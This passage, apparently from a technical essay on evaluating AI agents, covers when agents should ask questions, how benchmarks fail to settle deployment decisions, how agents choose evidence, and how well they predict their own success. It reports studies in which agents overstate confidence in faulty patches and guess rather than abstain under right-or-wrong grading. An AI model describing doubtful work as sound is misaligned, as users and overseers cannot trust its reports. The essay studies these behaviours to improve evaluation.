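The formula uses the same *g* and *d* for every gap, but in Huang and colleagues' experiment, success varied with the type of gap, from 34% when a constraint was ambiguous to zero when it was missing. When a constraint was missing, agents usually finished the task but broke the rule they hadn't been given. They asked questions in 32% of runs with a missing goal but only 5% of runs with a missing constraint, presumably because a missing goal is easier to notice.

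It also gives the agent only one attempt. Tang and colleagues let agents revise a rejected plan up to twice, and GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.979 to 0.623 even though it asked almost no questions. A rejection was itself a sign that something was wrong. In a workplace where somebody checks every result, agents that rarely ask questions will lose less than the formula predicts.

To fill a gap, an agent has to notice it, ask a useful question or find the right file, and then use the answer. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, separates some of these steps by recording how often agents ask the user and how much their performance improves per question. An answer may also come too late to help much. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that several theories of information-seeking predict this effect. In the `read_table` example, learning what the function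 should return for an empty file is more useful before the agent has written the patch than after.

The formula also has no penalty for asking questions. An agent that asked about everything would have a *d* close to 1 and would look ideal, although few people would want to work with it.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose that success is worth *V* to the user, failure costs *L*, and a question costs *c* in time and interruption. If the agent acts immediately, it succeeds with probability *p*, so acting is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If an answer would raise the probability to *p′*, asking first is worth *p′V* − (1 − *p′*)*L* − *c*. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the agent should ask when

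(*p′* − *p*)(*V* + *L*) > *c*.

The sum *V* + *L* appears because turning a failure into a success both gains the value of the work and avoids the damage.

Suppose an agent is 80% likely to be right about what `read_table` should do, and would be 95% likely after asking. Success is worth 10 and asking a question subtracts 2. If the patch will go straight into a payroll system, a failure might subtract 30. Acting without asking then has an expected value of 2 and asking first has an expected value of 6, so the agent should ask. If the user only wants a draft and a wrong one does no harm, the values are 8 for acting and 7.5 for asking, so the agent should act. Asking is better when a failure subtracts more than about 3.3.

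The agent is equally confident in both cases, so no rule based on confidence alone can get both right. A pass rate can't show which agents make this decision well, because it doesn't account for how much harm a failure does or how much a question burdens the user. Grading rules that reward guessing do so for the same reason.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of rule into a procedure for an existing language model. The model lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility. It then simulates the likely answers to several questions and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. The agent asks the question with the largest estimated improvement after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acts if no question would improve the choice by more than its penalty. Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1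 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. The procedure matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of the alternatives was to ask whenever confidence fell below a threshold.

An answer can reduce an agent's uncertainty without being useful. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which an answer can't have a positive value because it changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its permissions, nor the value of its later actions. Tang and colleagues calculate the value of each missing fact in their planning tasks. For each possible plan, they take the larger of the loss if the fact is true and the loss if it is false, then find the plan that makes this larger loss as small as possible. If the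 result is zero, one plan is best either way and the agent has no reason to ask. In one task, the requirement that vehicle 1 be back by 10:00 affects which plan is best, but a requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40 would not.

An agent also has less reason to ask a question when failures are easy to correct, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Suppose the user always notices a failure and can fix it at a loss of *r*. The user then gets the value of the work in any case, so the agent should ask only if (*p′* − *p*)*r* > *c*. With the same probabilities as before, *r* = 5 and *c* = 2, asking loses the user 2 and saves only 0.75 on average, so the agent should act and let the user correct any failure.

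Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared several methods on ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B and a simulated user. When the user could correct answers afterwards, their own procedure asked fewer clarifying questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method. Asking less can therefore reflect good judgement, but a benchmark that counted only questions would not show this.

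### When does a score settle a decision?

A third imaginary agent, C, has the same benchmark score as B (0.80) but fills only 20% of gaps. If half of all tasks have gaps, C succeeds 50% of the time in use and B 72.5%. An employer who needs a success rate of at least 70% should accept B and reject C, but can't tell them apart by their benchmark scores.

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a general test for this problem. A benchmark is complete for a decision only if all cases with the same benchmark evidence call for the same action. Formally, it is complete exactly when some rule *φ* gives *D* = *φ*(*E*) in every case, where *E* is the evidence about the case and *D* is the right action. These conditions are equivalent because a rule assigns only one action to the same evidence, and if cases with the same evidence always call for the same action, the rule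 can assign that action.

Further analysis of the same evidence therefore can't make an incomplete benchmark complete. If a statistic calculated from *E* were enough to determine the action, *E* itself would have been enough. The employer can't distinguish B from C by converting their scores to ranks or adding confidence intervals. The employer needs to measure something new, such as how each agent handles missing information.

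Mansouri and Arai compared two policies on data from scientific screening. In Tox21, a collection of toxicity data, they used a compound's results on seven laboratory tests to predict its result on another. In JARVIS, a collection of materials data, they used a material's predicted formation energy to decide whether its band gap, an electronic property, exceeded a threshold. The first policy followed the majority of earlier cases with the same or similar evidence. The second relied on those cases only if they all agreed, and otherwise measured the property directly.

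| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, following the majority | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Wrong decisions, measuring unclear cases | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cases decided without a new measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Highest measurement cost that pays off, as a share of the cost of an error | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The large drops in error are less impressive than they look, because the second policy measured the answer directly in more than 97% of cases. The bottom row matters more. It follows the same logic as the rule for asking, which is that a measurement is worth making if it costs less than the errors it prevents. For Tox21, the measurement has to be very cheap, because the existing evidence gives the right answer almost 99% of the time.

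Tox21 also shows how strict the definition is, since a single exception makes a group mixed. Mansouri and Arai report that 97.9% of the groups of compounds with identical evidence were mixed, meaning they contained both outcomes, yet following the majority was rarely wrong. Incomplete evidence can therefore be good enough in practice, and Mansouri and Arai give a looser version of the condition that allows a limited loss. They tested no agents, so their figures don't show how often agent benchmarks provide too little evidence to settle a decision. The definition still applies to agents because it doesn't depend on what the cases are.

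### The case for fixed inputs

By the same definition, a fixed-task score can be enough to reject an agent. If guessing works less well than knowing, success in use can't exceed *s* in the formula. An employer who needs 85% success can therefore reject both B and C based on their scores, without finding out how they handle gaps. This holds if agents get one attempt and the benchmark tasks are as hard as the employer's. A high score, however, doesn't guarantee success in use.

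Fixed inputs are also the best way to isolate ability. On 17 of Tang and colleagues' larger tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 1.0 when it had to ask for the facts and still had a loss of 0.59 when it received every fact, as in a fixed-task test, so it also had trouble with the planning itself. On the easy and medium tasks, all four models had losses close to zero with full information, so their failures there came from missing facts. Researchers need both conditions to tell these causes apart, so they should run fixed-task tests but not rely on them alone.

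Fixed task statements also make results more repeatable, because they remove the variation that users introduce. People answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and simulated users make errors of their own. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the user.

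Fixing a task's inputs doesn't remove all variation. On Huang and colleagues' complete tasks, agents succeeded at least once in three runs in 85% of cases, but all three times in only 67%. A repeatable test can also be wrong in the same way each time. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark.

Supporters of fixed inputs can also argue that they make comparisons fair because every agent starts with the same information. In an interactive test, an agent may get more information than an equally capable one because the way it phrases questions suits the simulated user. Fairness is a good reason to use fixed inputs when comparing how well agents carry out complete instructions. For other purposes, giving every agent complete information favours those that depend on it, as the GPT-5.6 results suggest.

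The scaffold can still affect an agent's success rate when the inputs are the same. On Huang and colleagues' complete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded 81% of the time in the scaffold NanoBot and 35% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed between 83% and 85% in all four scaffolds.

The most interesting defence is that help-seeking belongs to the product around the model, so a company could buy the model with the highest *s* and add its own software to decide when to ask. Some evidence supports this. In Huang and colleagues' incomplete tasks, the rate of asking varied more between scaffolds than between models, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 points. Most of the difference comes from one scaffold, NullClaw, where agents asked in 27% of runs, compared with 9% to 11% in the others. The procedures by Dong and colleagues and by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also work without retraining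 the model. In a household-planning test with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' procedure satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask, and it needed only around a fifth as many questions.

A company that builds its own product around a model can therefore obtain *s* and *d* separately, but only in part, because these procedures rely on the model to list the possible meanings, estimate their probabilities and predict the effect of an answer. If the model gives the wrong interpretation a high probability, the software around it will calculate that there is no need to ask. The defence also doesn't apply to customers who buy a finished agent such as Claude Code or Codex. They are also buying the product's decisions about when to ask, which a fixed-task score doesn't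 measure.

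## Can an agent choose what to look at?

Everything an agent reads, runs or tests takes time or money, and only some of it turns out to be useful. Decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, gives an exact rule for whether another look is worth that time or money.

### The value of an observation

The value of an observation is the expected result of the best action after seeing it, minus the expected result of the best action now, minus the cost of looking. In symbols,

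value = E[max E(*u* | *a*, *o*)] − max E(*u* | *a*) − *c*,

where *u* is the result, *a* is an action, *o* is what the agent sees and *c* is the cost. Each maximum is over the possible actions. The outer average covers everything the agent might see, because it has to decide whether to look before it knows what it will find.

Suppose a fault lies in module A with probability 0.6 or module B with probability 0.4. The agent can make one fix, and the right fix earns 10 points. Fixing A immediately yields 6 points on average. Reading a log that shows which module is faulty subtracts 1 point, so reading it first yields 9 points, and the net value of the observation is 3 points.

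If a less reliable log indicates the right module with probability *r*, following it yields 10*r* on average, so reading it is worthwhile only when *r* is above 0.7. At 0.6, the agent may as well fix A whichever module the log indicates, so reading it wastes 1. The previous section's rule for asking uses the same calculation, with a person as the source.

A benchmark that includes the log in the prompt doesn't test whether an agent would choose to read it. An agent that would have gone straight to the log gets the same score as one that would have fixed A without looking, or one that would have read forty irrelevant files first.

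Under the formula, an agent should stop looking when no remaining observation has a positive value. But an agent that considers one observation at a time can stop too early. For example, the log might identify the faulty module only by a number, and a separate file might list which number belongs to which module. Each is useless without the other, so an agent that judges them separately will read neither.

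### Diagnosis at a price

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which the agent is charged for the information it requests. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The agent can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis. Another language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it specifically. Each round of questions costs $300, and most test prices come from the price list of a large US health system.

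The researchers tested models with a simple prompt and built a scaffold, MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks for errors.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
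|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |

The doctors' score is a poor guide to human ability because they were all generalists, worked on only the 56 most recent cases, and could not consult search engines, reference works or colleagues.

Comparing o3 with and without the scaffold gives better evidence of how well it chooses what to look at. With the scaffold, o3 spent 40% less and did at least as well (the 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant), so o3 alone was paying for many tests it did not need. Nori and colleagues read through cases where the two versions disagreed and found that o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable for its current guess instead of tests that would separate the remaining possibilities.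 In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. Alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the scaffold, it first asked the patient about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a targeted test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

The scaffold also changed how the model interpreted its findings, so better choices may not explain all of the improvement. No model received the complete case at the start, so we cannot tell how many of o3's errors came from not ordering the right test and how many from misreading the results.

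In the main runs, agents could order several tests at once. In a smaller experiment, MAI-DxO had to make its requests one at a time. Its accuracy on the 56 most recent cases stayed at 83.9%, but the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, presumably because earlier results made some of the other tests unnecessary.

Ordering tests may help an agent more here than in a hospital, for two reasons. First, the gatekeeper invents some of the results, and because it knows the diagnosis, these may fit it more neatly than real results would. Agents often requested findings that were not in the published case. In pilot runs the gatekeeper replied that these were unavailable, from which the agent could tell that it was on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. Doctors who reviewed 508 replies objected to only eight. In a sample run that the researchers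 print, the gatekeeper invented both the biopsy and the leg X-rays that supported the agent's leading theory. Second, none of the patients is healthy, so an agent never loses marks for finding a disease in a healthy person.

### Naming the missing fact

*QuestBench* (2025) tests a narrower skill. It gives a model a logic, planning or maths problem with one necessary fact missing, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. Only this choice is scored, so a model that picks the right question gets full marks even if it would have misused the answer.

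On the two sets of maths problems, o1-preview picked the right question 98% and 91% of the time, but only 50% of the time in logic and 42% in planning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well in maths (95% and 91%) but much worse in logic (30%) and planning (8%). Prompting the models to reason step by step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%.

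These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The contrast between maths and logic is more interesting. In a short maths problem, the missing quantity is often the only unknown. A logic problem can have many unknowns, and learning most of them would give the model new information without settling the answer, so only one of the questions it could ask has any value under the formula.

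### Evidence that arrives in pieces

An agent that finds the right evidence still has to use it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this by giving models the same instruction either whole or in pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one further fact per message. The facts arrive whether or not the model asks for them, so the experiment measures how well models use information, not how well they choose what to look for.

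The researchers ran 15 models on 600 instructions, ten times in each of three conditions. A language model played the user.

1. The model receives the original instruction.
2. The model receives all the pieces in one message, as a list.
3. The model receives the pieces over several messages.

The list controls for rewording. On average, models kept about 95% of their original score with the list but only 61% when the pieces came separately. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 98% and 62%. Scores fell even though models could make several attempts in a split conversation, which ended as soon as an attempt was correct. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two pieces were enough to cause the problem.

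Scores on a model's best runs (the 90th percentile for each instruction) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. In another form of stopping too early, models often wrote a complete answer while information was still arriving, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on that answer.

Laban and Hayashi also tried adding a last message that repeated every piece. On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% with the list, 59% with separate pieces, and 77% with separate pieces followed by the repeated message. It then had the same facts as in the list condition, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, including its own answers.

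Later work suggests that this isn't a fixed limit of language models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. They report a method that substantially reduces the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training five models to handle split instructions and concludes that the problem is "largely closeable", but it tests only conversations in which each message adds information. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) looks at users who change what they want, and finds that frontier models (the most capable available) sometimes treat content that no longer applies as still in force. Agents at work will encounter plenty of such content, for example in outdated documentation.

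### Where to look and when to stop

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESI-BENCH*, compared models and people on 3,081 questions about simulated rooms, such as whether two teddy bears are touching. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 and 28 people answered under four conditions:

- one view from the starting position
- 30 views along a random path from the same position
- up to 30 steps of their own choice, which could include picking things up or pouring them out
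- the views along a path prepared in advance to reveal the answer

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the 29 types of task.

| Task | Who answered | One view | Random views | Own choice | Prepared views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects touching? | GPT-5 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 64.2 | 90.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 | 60.8 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
| | People | 35.8 | 40.8 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
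| What shape do the objects form? | GPT-5 | 25.3 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | Gemini 3.1 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 44.6 |
| | People | 32.4 | 33.5 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

With prepared views, GPT-5 did about as well as people on the first task, but it scored 24 points lower when it had to choose the views itself. Its main weakness on that task was choosing views. Gemini 3.1 gained only four points from the prepared views, so most of its remaining errors came from how it used them. On the second task, GPT-5 scored 26% even with prepared views, and choosing better views would not have helped.

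Across all the tasks, exploring raised Gemini 3.1's average accuracy from 42.5% to 56.9%. People who explored reached 75.3%.

The random views test whether extra information distracts a model. Real models can't always ignore information they don't need, although in theory an agent that could would do no worse for having it. With 29 extra views, GPT-5 did worse on 11 types of task and better on 16, while Gemini 3.1 did worse on 16 and better on nine. Hong and colleagues conclude that unselected views often add noise. But averaged over all 29 types, each model's accuracy changed by less than one point, so it would be fairer to call the extra views useless. They may not have shown the important spot, or the models may have struggled to combine so many images.

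The formula for the value of an observation assumes that the agent will take the best action after looking, so it needs a correction when it describes a real agent. If irrelevant material sometimes leads the agent to a worse action, observing that material has a negative value even when it requires no time or resources.

The researchers also compared how people and models explored. The figures are percentages of runs.

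| | People | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the scene from clearly different viewpoints | 71.8 | 43.5 | 39.2 |
| Found a view that separated competing answers or counted against the first one | 62.7 | 31.5 | 28.7 |
| Changed their answer after further views | 41.3 | 18.9 | 16.4 |

Models often kept moving in the same direction and collected views that added little new information. In one run, a model had to decide whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed cupboard, moved back and to the left, never looked from an angle that could have proved it wrong, and gave the same wrong answer with more confidence.

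Hong and colleagues also say that models stick rigidly to their first impression. The table supports this less than it seems to, because an agent has no reason to change its first answer unless it sees evidence against it, and models saw such evidence only half as often as people did. Dividing the last row by the one above gives 0.66 for people, 0.60 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.57 for GPT-5. These ratios are rough, since the runs in one row need not be among the runs in the other, but they suggest that much of the difference in changing answers comes from the choice of views.

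The prompt told the models not to answer until they had enough evidence, yet they often answered confidently after a few steps. Raising the step limit didn't solve this. Gemini 3.1's accuracy rose quickly as the limit went from 5 to 15 steps, was nearly flat after 30, and fell slightly beyond 40.

### Looking in a noisy world

In most of Hong and colleagues' tasks, the room stays the same unless the agent moves something, and the images are accurate. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses a game that changes on its own and can show the agent wrong information. The agent must collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. In each game, up to 20% of squares may be shown incorrectly and up to 10% of moves may fail. Hazards spread, and later in the game the agent's actions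 become less reliable or use more energy. The agent can use energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden squares nearby.

| Games won | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The models differed in how much energy they spent on looking. GPT-5 mini spent the most early in the game, and it revealed more squares when more were hidden, so it adjusted how much it looked to how much it needed to see. It also won in the fewest steps, but the step counts include only won games, and GPT-5 mini won fewer games than most models, so its wins may have been the easier games. Qwen3 rarely looked, used up its energy interacting with its surroundings, and won one game out of 150.

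Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with the size of the grid, but some of those changes are probably chance. They ran only 50 games per size, so most of these percentages have a standard error of about 7 points, and Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest grid by a single game. They also varied one difficulty at a time and found that moderate noise sometimes helped. Those results are too weak to rely on, because each setting had only five games and a single win changes the score by 20 points.

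### Separating the choice of evidence from its use

Psychologists use a yoked design to separate the effect of choosing evidence from the effect of receiving it. They pair subjects so that one chooses what to look at and the other receives the same evidence in the same order. If the two then perform differently, the evidence they saw can't explain the difference.

With AI agents, researchers could also swap the roles. Suppose two agents, M and N, each search a large set of files and then answer questions. The table gives invented percentages of correct answers.

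| | M answers | N answers |
|---|---|---|
| M chose the files | 60 | 80 |
| N chose the files | 40 | 60 |

Both agents score 60% when working alone. The swap shows that M chooses better files and N uses files better. A benchmark that supplied the right files would put N well ahead, even though the two score the same when they have to find the files themselves.

The prepared views in Hong and colleagues' experiment come close to a yoked condition, because the models received evidence they hadn't chosen. But the views came from a path GPT-4o proposed with access to a description of the whole scene, not from another participant's exploration. To complete the design, researchers would give GPT-5 the views people chose and people the views GPT-5 chose.

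Researchers can also start a fresh copy of the same model and give it the evidence that an earlier run collected, which is impossible with people. If the copy does better, the evidence was good enough and something else hurt the earlier run, such as committing to an answer too soon. Comparing GPT-4o's 91% with the list to its 77% after the reminder is a similar test, except that the simulated user decided what to reveal next.

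A yoked result, in which one agent works from observations another agent chose, needs careful interpretation because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already suspects. An agent that suspects an object is only a reflection will look behind the mirror, but the resulting picture of a blank wall may mean nothing to an agent without that suspicion. An agent can therefore do badly with borrowed evidence because another agent chose it to test its own suspicion. Giving each agent evidence from several others would show whether it does badly with all of it or only with some.

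### What an agent opened and what influenced it

Most scaffolds record every file and web page that an agent opens, but this record doesn't show which of them the agent relied on. In the doctoral dissertation *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, Dammu (2026) argues for evaluating access to evidence and use of evidence separately. In the dissertation's experiments, retrieved documents raised models' accuracy most on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and less on iAgentBench, where the model has to combine information from several sources. On iAgentBench, a gap remained even after models received the documents.

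If an agent opened the log and then fixed module A, the record looks the same whether it relied on the log, had already decided to fix A, or found the same fact in another file.

To find out whether a log influenced an agent's fix, researchers have to change the log and run the agent again. If they edit the log to name module B instead and the agent now fixes B, the log influenced it. They need to run the agent many times on both versions to allow for chance variation. Deleting the log is a weaker test than editing it, because if a second file contains the same fact, the agent may still fix the right module even though it relied on the log the first time.

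A record of opened files also can't show whether the agent had good reason to stop. In HiL-Bench, a test of help-seeking, an agent can discover that information is missing only by exploring. An agent that opened two files may have had all it needed, or it may have missed a gap.

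## Does an agent know when it is likely to be wrong?

When an agent stops searching and submits its work, it implicitly predicts that the work is good enough. Researchers usually test how accurate an agent's predictions of its own success are by prompting the model for a probability of success and comparing its answers with the results.

### Ten tasks and three sets of confidences

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds at six. The table shows three sets of confidences that it might have stated.

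| Tasks | Result | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Success | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | Failure | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 6–7 | Success | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 8–10 | Failure | 60% | 40% | 80% |

Calibration error measures how far an agent's stated confidence is from its success rate. It is calculated by grouping tasks with similar confidence, finding the difference between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaging those differences, weighted by group size. The flat set has an error of zero because the agent stated 60% confidence and succeeded 60% of the time. The graded set also has an error of zero because the agent succeeded on four of the five tasks at 80% and two of the five at 40%. In the inflated set, confidence is off by 10 points for a group of six tasks and by 80 points for a group of four, so the error is 0.38.

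The flat set is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which four tasks failed. Telling successes from failures is a separate ability, called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Confidences assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

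The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better.

A risk-coverage curve plots the agent's error rate (risk) against the share of tasks it attempts (coverage), assuming it attempts only the tasks it is most confident about. The error rate is 40% for every set when the agent attempts all ten tasks, but it depends on the agent's discrimination when the agent attempts only the five it is most confident about.

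| | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Error rate at half coverage | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The inflated set has the worst calibration error and the worst Brier score, but it is the easiest to correct, because anyone who had seen the results could replace 90% with 100% and 80% with 0%. The flat set has the same confidence for successes and failures, so no conversion can correct it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) similarly notes that temperature scaling, a standard way of adjusting confidences afterwards, can lower calibration error without changing the model. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows when it is wrong.

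### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

As the first section showed, SWE-bench's scoring gives an agent no reason to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best policy on a test that gives one point for a success and nothing for anything else, regardless of the model's confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this right-or-wrong grading.

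They propose charging for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. If the agent is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. Answering therefore pays only when the agent's confidence exceeds *t*.

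With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The September 2025 version of the paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) An agent that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The earlier payroll patch has the same threshold, since a success was worth 10 and a failure subtracted 30.

Applied to the ten tasks, an agent that follows its stated confidence would score as follows.

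| | Flat | Graded | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted (confidence above 75%) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The agent that attempts every task ranks first under right-or-wrong grading and last under the penalty. The inflated set does badly under the penalty despite its perfect discrimination, because all its confidences are above the threshold. An agent needs discrimination to tell which tasks it is more likely to get wrong, and calibration to tell whether that likelihood is high enough to skip them.

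Some exams for people have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would match the harm an error does, and that this harm varies by user and application. They would still rather have benchmarks state a somewhat arbitrary threshold than leave it unstated, because a model can adapt to a stated one.

The proof is about the best policy for a test-taker. It doesn't measure how much of current models' overconfidence comes from grading. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't reward a false statement of confidence, since an agent could submit a guess, label it 30% likely to be right, and lose nothing. The argument therefore explains why agents submit doubtful work better than it explains why they describe that work as sound.

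### Predicting success on whole tasks

Agents can describe faulty work as sound. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in four files. Separate copies of the same models estimated the chance of success, either from the task and repository before any work had begun, or from the finished patch. In a variation on the second condition, the prompt told the reviewing copy to look for bugs first.

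| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a hunt for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a hunt for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

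Every average estimate is far too high, and the AUROC values are not much better than chance. They are also imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates before starting work is 0.50 to 0.75. All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before seeing the patch than after reviewing it, but none of those differences is statistically significant.

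Someone who knew only a model's average success rate could have predicted its results better than the model did after studying the code. If GPT-5.2-Codex had stated its average of 35% for every task, its Brier score would have been 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23 (lower is better). The best score that any of the methods achieved for it was 0.31. A constant estimate would also have beaten the best method for Gemini 3 Pro (0.17 against 0.51) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.20 against 0.26).

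The bug hunt lowered the estimates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them about as much for good patches (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). A simple statistical correction to the ordinary reviews would have cut that model's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. For the other two models, estimates fell further on bad patches, which suggests that the hunt found some real faults, though the differences could also be due to chance. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed, a one-line change that added a missing search field. The bug-hunting copy noticed that a later function would drop the field again and gave the patch 25%.

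Asking a second model would probably not help, because all three were overconfident. Before starting work, their predictions of success or failure agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a test of only 25 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave higher estimates to GPT-5.2-Codex's patches than to its own.

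The experiment may underestimate what a working agent could know. The reviewing copies hadn't done the work, and they couldn't see test results because they had read-only access. An agent that can run a program and see it crash has better evidence. But *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in a different set-up. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks with each of three ways of reporting uncertainty, and its calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

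### Has better accuracy brought better calibration?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and rated its own confidence after finishing.

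Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Newer agents therefore state more realistic confidence, but on open-ended research tasks they are no better at telling which of their answers are wrong.

Some of the improvement in calibration could come from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.40 when it succeeds at half its tasks and zero when it succeeds at 90% of them, even if it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Rising accuracy with unchanged confidence would produce the pattern on GAIA, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models' confidence stayed fairly well aligned with their results on harder tasks,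 where a constant 90% would have been too high.

The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use as their overall measure of predictability, has a similar weakness. An agent that always states its true average success rate gets 0.25 if that rate is 50%, and 0.09 if it is 90%. An agent can therefore get a better score just by failing less often.

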